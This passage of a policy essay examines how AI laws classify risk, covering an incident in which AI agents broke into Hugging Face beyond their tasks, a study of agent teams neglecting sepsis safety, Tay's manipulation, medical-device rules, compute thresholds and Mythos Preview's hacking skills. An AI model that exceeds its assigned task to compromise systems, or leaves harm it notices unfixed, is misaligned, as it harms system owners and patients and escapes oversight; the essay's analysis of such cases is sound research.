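After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model tries to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. It found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. A danger rating for the model alone would not reflect that difference.

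### Responsibility in teams of agents

The agents in the July incident went far beyond their assigned tasks. Agents can also cause harm by sticking too strictly to their tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligning AI Teams* when they gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

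One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 would cost $500 each, which gives an average of

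(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, which involved balancing misinformation against page views in a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or its result on the other task.

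Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing the program, noticing harm and fixing it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

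The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

The single agents and the teams both worked without human supervision, so a scale based on the user's role would not distinguish them. Training agents to stay within their tasks could prevent another break-in like the one in July, but the results suggest it could also make a programmer agent more likely to ignore a dangerous fault in somebody else's part of the program.

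### Incidents without a count of runs

Wijk and colleagues had at least a rough total of the agents that OpenAI launched, including those that never joined the attack. Incident records usually lack this total because nobody files a report when an agent finishes its work without trouble. To compare Level 2 with Level 5, a researcher would need the number of runs at each level, along with the access and monitoring the agents had. Anthropic's data, by contrast, include almost a million actions but little information about what happened afterwards.

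The July figures cannot fill this gap for ordinary use because the agents ran with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents also influenced one another, so a researcher calculating an incident rate could count the break-in as one incident or as 700.

As with car crashes, the incident count also depends on how many incidents a company hears about. This matters most for Level 5 agents, because their users take no part in the work and may never notice a mistake.

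## Case reports of harm from fixed and learning systems

Popular classifications often separate machines that only react from machines that learn. If learning were what made software dangerous, fixed programs would rarely appear among the worst cases. Incident counts are a poor test of this because they seldom include how much the software was used. But inquiries and hospital studies describe a few cases in enough detail to judge whether the software learned and whether learning contributed much to the harm.

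### Robodebt's averaging rule

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

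Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. The student's annual income is 13 × A$1,200 = A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported no income while on the benefit, but the rule implies A$7,800 of undeclared earnings over those 13 fortnights.

An expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings, since the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

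According to Information Age, 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices gave evidence to the inquiry.

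The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In the preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described averaging as "patently unreliable" but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. For example, tribunal members had repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the government carried on for years.

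Robodebt did not learn from data, and its only calculation was simple arithmetic. The EU AI Act's definition of AI would almost certainly exclude it, because people wrote the whole rule. Without that exclusion, Robodebt would have fallen under the Act's high-risk rules, which cover systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

The Standard reports that the commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. This remedy did not depend on whether the software learns.

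### The Dutch childcare benefits score

The Dutch tax authority used a learning system to screen applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, officials then examined the applications with the highest scores.

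The wider fraud detection system wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, many of them from immigrant backgrounds. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes tens of thousands of families whom the authority's debts pushed into poverty, and more than a thousand children taken into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. These figures cover the whole affair, and not all of the harm can be attributed to the model, which picked files for checking. Officials applying the authority's rules then imposed debts on suspected parents.

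In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully processed applicants' dual nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority should have deleted these records in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator's chair, quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination.

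A hand-written rule that added risk points for a second passport would have discriminated in much the same way. Learning could have made matters worse. If two groups each make errors in 5% of their claims, and officials check 1,000 claims from the first group but only 100 from the second, they will find about 50 errors in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on these totals without allowing for the number of checks would rate the first group as far riskier and send even more of its claims for checking. The regulator's finding about nationality does not depend on this kind of feedback loop.

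The reports call the algorithm "self-learning", which can mean that developers trained it on past claims or that it kept updating in use. Article 3(1) would very probably cover both, since adaptiveness is optional. The main doubt is whether the model was a simple regression, because lawyers dispute whether the definition covers those.

The risk tier is clearer. This model would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, even though officials checked its output. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they only do preparatory work for a human decision, which might otherwise cover a filter that selects files, but the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as this model did.

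The Dutch Data Protection Authority has since stopped treating the distinction between AI and other algorithms as important for this kind of work. Its *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023) covers everything from a single static algorithm to neural networks, without separating algorithms from AI. In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop large-scale profiling for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

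### A sepsis model that stayed the same

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records. The model scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes so that staff can start treatment early. The first version, released in 2018, was a form of logistic regression. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. The model did not keep learning once it was in use in hospitals.

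*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the first as higher risk only 63% of the time. Epic had reported a figure of 76% to 83%.

At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom 843, or about 12%, had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. That would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more cases.

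The model's design explains much of the shortfall. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, points out that Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such data by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which is little help to those doctors.

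The study does not show how many patients the model harmed. Doctors may have treated many of the patients it missed, as they would have without it. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, so its potential benefit was small. No official inquiry examined the model, and the evidence comes from hospital researchers.

The Covid-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients, but the model stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first Covid case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

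*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. Before Covid, fever was a better sign of bacterial sepsis. The explanation is plausible, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the alerts may have been justified.

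In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which used a different technique and let each hospital tune it on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. Local tuning may have helped, but Epic had also changed other parts of the design. At thresholds where the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

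As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. The first version is probably AI under the AI Act because a computer learned its weights from patient records, but this depends on the dispute over logistic regression. The second version, which builds decision trees from data, is much more clearly AI. The case for regulating the first version as AI may therefore be weaker, even though it is less accurate. If either version counts as a medical device, its use in urgent treatment would probably make it high-risk.

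### Tay and learning from the public

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was meant to learn more about language as people chatted with it. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan deliberately sent Tay offensive material, and it began to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

Staff did not approve each message before Tay posted it. No public inquiry followed, and no one has counted the people the messages hurt. In a blog post, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack and admitted a "critical oversight" but did not explain how the attack worked.

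That omission makes Microsoft's Tay, the most famous failure of a learning system, harder to interpret. PCWorld reported that many people believed that attackers used the command "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrases and added them to its vocabulary. A simple reflex program could repeat a phrase on command without learning anything. Learning matters only for the offensive messages that Tay later sent to other people, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there were without Microsoft's records.

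Article 3(1) would cover Tay, which generated content and was designed to adapt. But casual conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses. A company that released Tay in the EU today would mainly have to ensure that users knew they were dealing with an AI system.

### Definition and risk tier compared

The table treats each system as if it had been introduced in the EU under the AI Act. The third column concerns the Act's definition of AI, and the last concerns the system's use, whether or not it meets that definition.

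| System | Did it change through use? | Is it an AI system? | Is the use high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Almost certainly not | Yes, reclaiming benefits |
| Dutch risk score | Possibly; reports call it "self-learning" | Very probably | Probably, benefits and profiling |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | No | Probably, but disputed | Probably, if it is a medical device |
| Tay | Designed to | Yes | No |

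The definition excludes Robodebt, which raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people, but includes Tay, a chatbot that ran for a day. The risk tiers are a better guide to harm because they depend on what people use a system for, but they apply only to systems that already meet the definition.

Four cases cannot show whether fixed systems cause harm more often than learning ones. People know about these systems because something went wrong, while many fixed programs calculate benefits correctly and never prompt a public inquiry. The number of people harmed also depends heavily on scale. Robodebt affected so many people partly because a national government ran it, and the same rule in a small town might have produced a few dozen wrong debts. The cases do refute the claim that software is safe because it is simple and never changes.

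### How "locked" and "adaptive" became American practice

Medical regulators have gone further than the AI Act in treating learning after release as a legal problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and manufacturers usually have to apply again if they later make a significant change. This review process is poorly suited to a program that keeps changing itself.

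The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The algorithm first learns from new cases, and an update then puts the changed version into use.

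The FDA kept the distinction between locked and learning software separate from its measure of risk. Its four risk categories, taken from an international forum of device regulators, sort software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output determines treatment. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in category IV, the highest, and software that only informs the care of a minor condition is in category I, regardless of whether the software is locked or continues to learn.

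The paper also introduced the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future changes in advance. The FDA acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the whole scheme. Congress provided a legal basis for the plans in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer need not apply again for a change that follows an authorised plan. Two conditions limit this freedom:

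- The device must remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer cannot sell an inadequate device and promise that it will learn.
- When another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device, it must use the version that the FDA originally reviewed. Later changes cannot become the new baseline without review.

The statute took the phrase "predetermined change control plan" from the FDA's paper, which is strong evidence that the agency's work influenced the law. The statute does not use the paper's words "locked" and "adaptive" or mention AI or learning, and in the webinar transcript FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency's Jessica Paulsen confirms that it applies to all types of device. Congress thus turned a concern about learning software into a rule about planned changes, which works equally well for a manufacturer that retrains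 a model by hand.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. For example, the maker of a program that finds breast lesions might plan to retrain it on more scans and release the new version only if it misses no more lesions than the old version on a set of test images. Plans are optional, and JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains that they can cover both automatic and manual changes.

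### How many authorised devices learn in use

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan.

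That figure may include devices whose plans only allow engineers to retrain the model and release an update, so it does not measure how many devices learn in use. The number that do is unknown but probably very small. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review, describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were involved in 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. If nearly all of these devices were locked, then locked devices fail too. But there are too few learning devices to compare the two rates, and the device count does not measure how many patients each device served.

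### The argument for treating learning as a risk

The best argument against letting systems learn during use is that later changes can invalidate earlier safety tests, as the OECD points out. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the same concern about devices that diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

Let *R*(*m*, *p*) be the rate of harmful errors when model *m* is used on patient population *p*. Testing before release estimates *R*(*m*₀, *p*₀). After some time *t*, the error rates are:

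- **Fixed model:** *R*(*m*₀, *p*ₜ)
- **Learning model:** *R*(*m*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

Both models' rates can differ from the tested rate because the patients change, and the learning model's rate can also differ because the model has changed. If every hospital's copy learns from local patients, there may soon be hundreds of versions to test. A fixed model is easier to investigate after an accident because engineers can rerun the same version on the same records.

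China has accepted this argument in its strictest form. It does not allow medical devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* explains that EU device law has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn in use, so manufacturers may lock them anyway.

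A drawback of locking a model is that it cannot adjust when patients change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. In a group of 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, including 11 with sepsis, the model would be expected to miss one more sepsis case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining for many kinds of dataset shift.

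However, a manufacturer can retrain a system without continuous learning by training a new version, testing it and then replacing the old one. This gives most of the benefit while keeping a known version in use. The testing argument therefore justifies extra checks on systems that change themselves, but not relaxing checks on fixed systems, since the Epic model needed monitoring even though its formula stayed the same.

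### Chatbots that remember

Language models with memory make the line between locked and adaptive harder to draw. Many chatbots save notes about a user and use them in later conversations. The model's parameters may stay fixed, but its answers change as the notes accumulate. The model looks locked if the notes count as part of the input, but adaptive if they count as part of the system. Even a chatbot that has no memory and has learned nothing fails the FDA's test for a locked algorithm if it generates its words partly at random, because the same input can then give different results.

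The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list of authorised devices in September 2026. None of them used generative AI or a large language model, so the list offers no precedent for devices that do.

Stored text can affect a system's behavior as much as retraining can. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, what each agent could do depended partly on what others had posted on the message board. A hospital chatbot might store a note that a patient takes no other medicines and keep relying on it after the patient starts a new drug. Testing the chatbot with an empty memory would not reveal this fault, so testers would have to load it with long histories, including outdated and deliberately false notes, and repeat the tests.

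## Capability tests of generality and training compute

The heaviest duties in the laws on frontier AI depend mostly on a model's generality and training compute, regardless of whether it keeps learning after release. Legislators use generality and compute as proxies for danger, reasoning that more compute makes a model more capable in general, that general capability brings dangerous abilities such as hacking, and that these abilities lead to harm.

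Each step may hold only loosely, and each loose step weakens the link between compute and harm. Suppose each of the three steps has a correlation of 0.8 and compute affects harm in no other way. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in harm.

### Compute and general capability

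The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend.

Test scores rise closely enough with training compute that when a company does not disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI, which publishes the index, sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark results. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a huge one, but not to tell whether a model near a legal threshold is above or below it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25.

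The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

Algorithmic improvements let developers get the same performance from less training compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Developers can also distil a stronger model, or let a model do more computation each time somebody uses it, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

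Meanwhile, frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.6 a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). To see how these trends affect a fixed threshold, suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU figure. Three rivals match its performance in different ways, and a fourth company increases its training compute at the industry rate.

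| Company | What it does | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rival | Uses better methods two years later, after three halvings | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Second rival | Trains 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens written by the original model | 2.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Third rival | Lets a smaller model write 50 times as much before it answers | 8 × 10^24 | No |
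| Fourth company | Spends 3 × 10^24 one year and 4.6 times as much the next | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The threshold misses three models that perform as well as the original and covers one that may be worse. Counting the compute used to generate the second rival's synthetic data, as Recital 111 of the AI Act requires, would hardly change this. If the original model has 400 billion parameters, generating 10 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

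The third rival's extra computation happens after training, so none of it counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. This omission matters more as companies build more capacity to run models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

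### Measuring generality directly

Regulators could test for generality instead of inferring it from compute. They could count a model's uses, but the count depends on how they describe those uses. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a system that looks very general if its use is described as "social media" but much less general if it is described as predicting the next token. By the broader standard, ordinary encryption software would be even more general.

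Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, count abilities rather than uses. They wrote the framework for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Starting from a list of 14 cognitive abilities inspired by research on human intelligence, they chose four groups, ranging from attention and search to quantitative and logical reasoning. The test then has four steps:

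1. A language model rates each of more than 16,000 test questions for how much it demands of each ability. Human reviewers have checked this rating method.
2. The model under test answers the questions. When scoring one ability at a given level, testers leave out questions that demand more than that level of another ability. Otherwise, a model might fail a reading question because of the arithmetic in it.
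3. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly.
4. Testers combine the scores, either by averaging them or by setting a pass mark for each group and requiring, say, three passes out of four.

Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 models. The choice of average usually changed the result by less than 0.1 of a level, but the cut-off greatly affected how many models passed. Eight passed at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, OpenAI's o1, at 4.5. The table gives the results for five of the models. Its last column is based on Epoch AI's compute estimates and the models' sizes.

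| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 3.5? | At 4.0? | At 4.5? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

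The distilled model scores higher than the largest Llama model, which has more than twelve times as many parameters. By the usual formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would have to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many tokens as the Llama model used. Some of the distilled model's advantage probably comes from reasoning at length before it answers, which the threshold also does not count.

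Burden and colleagues suggest, without prescribing a cut-off, that a score of 4.0 fits what experts would call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o averages only 3.90. The largest Llama model also scores below 4.0, although its training compute is high enough that it is presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Only general-purpose models can be classified that way under the Act, so a cut-off of 4.0 could free this Llama model from the Act's heaviest duties for models.

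The scale also needs a clearer connection to the Act's requirement that a model perform tasks "competently". Burden and colleagues propose calibrating it so that only about one person in 10,000 could solve a problem at level 4. People would ordinarily call someone competent at a much lower level. The researchers have not yet calibrated the scale this way, so the scores above do not show how the models compare with people.

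Even a well-calibrated version of the test would measure generality, not danger. The four groups chosen for the test exclude some of the 14 abilities, including planning, which an agent needs to carry out a long attack on a computer network, and understanding other people's minds, which a chatbot needs to run a convincing scam.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly separates generality, the range of tasks a model performs, from its capability relative to other models. A small chatbot that runs on a phone may translate, write poems and help with homework, but do all three rather badly. It is general, but it would give a skilled attacker little help.

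### From general capability to hacking

METR measures general progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 27-hour horizon may itself take more or less than 27 hours on such tasks.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the doubling time was about 110 days. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

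Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even on software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

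These weaknesses are less reassuring for hacking than for office work. Training models by trial and error is easiest when a computer can check the result, and a computer can check whether an attack on a test system succeeded. An attacker may also tolerate a success rate that an employer would not. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the model always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. A time horizon does not distinguish between these cases.

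Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, is the best-documented case of a model with a dangerous ability. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose language model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on its ability to find software flaws and, separately, to exploit them.

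The evidence of improvement in exploiting flaws is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulation that no other model had completed.

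The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

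In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi argues that Mythos fits the existing trend if one accounts for a renewed increase in model size. If so, scale raised general ability and hacking ability together, as supporters of compute thresholds would expect. The results for small models suggest that exploiting flaws depends more on scale than recognising them does.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. General scores may therefore overstate how well open models can hack, although the two measurements cover different models and dates.

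A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3, the highest-ranked open model for hacking. It produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A model that can still attack unpatched browsers can fall outside the AI Act's systemic-risk class simply because its rivals improve.

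### Narrow models in biology

A narrow model can be dangerous. Some specialised biology models predict how changing a protein affects its function, which helps vaccine designers but could also help someone make a pathogen more harmful. Such a model may be unable to answer a question in English, so it would not count as general-purpose under the AI Act, however much harm its predictions could enable.

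Training compute would not reveal what a biology model can do. Epoch AI included biology models in its search for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and found no publicly disclosed one of that size. President Biden's revoked executive order made a better attempt to cover them by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological data, but this still measured only the size of the training run.

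How much specialised biology models add to the danger is harder to establish than it is for models used in hacking. A person who misuses a prediction about a protein still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while an attack program can run as soon as a model has written it. A language model could also make a specialised model more dangerous by explaining how to use it. Scientists already use both kinds. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

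Gary Marcus argues in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI does not need to be AGI to cause harm. The test results support this, since models that judge arguments poorly can still break into a browser.

### From dangerous ability to harm

AI models that are better at hacking have not yet produced a visible rise in harm to the public. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, the polls covered a short period, and people often do not know that their data has been stolen. Such polls would also show little about attacks on hospitals or power companies.

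*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a worrying wave of critical flaws that emerged in October in widely used software, including the PHP programming language, and reports that security teams were under strain. Lambert took the teams' efforts as a sign that the system was working. Disclosing more flaws can even reduce harm if the software's owners fix them before attackers use them.

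The harm therefore depends on who gets a model first and how fast defenders respond. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. A law based on compute or ability would put the model in the same class even if Anthropic had released it to everyone.

An EU study proposes adding reach, meaning how many people use a model, as a measure of systemic risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, while those with millions could face more oversight. Reach is a good measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but a poor one for hacking, where one user may be enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no public users.

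### How many models cross the legal thresholds

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It left out another 22 that might also have exceeded that threshold. The 33 include video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as well as language models. Some of the compute estimates are speculative because the companies did not disclose enough about the training.

The first model found above California's threshold of 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. If the central projection is right, California's threshold will cover about as many models at the start of 2027 as the EU's did in mid-2025. A threshold ten times higher would have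 delayed the growth in the number of models covered by only about a year and a half.

The number of models above the EU's threshold has also been growing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 floating-point operations in the following months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, explained that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies.

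### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter that regulators can apply before a model's release. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year, Sara Hooker argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk and would become a worse one.

Newer data support Hooker's argument that training compute is a weak proxy. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores higher than one well over the EU threshold, and computation at the time of use does not count toward that threshold. The threshold has also become outdated quickly. If frontier compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023 would have to be 97 times higher three years later, or nearly 10^27, to keep pace with the largest training runs.

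But raising the threshold that far would release many models from the heavier duties even though they were no less capable than before. This is the main difficulty with updating it. The threshold should rise with the frontier if its purpose is to watch the few most advanced models, but it should arguably fall if the purpose is to find models that can do serious damage, because better methods make the same ability available for less compute. A lower threshold would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless.

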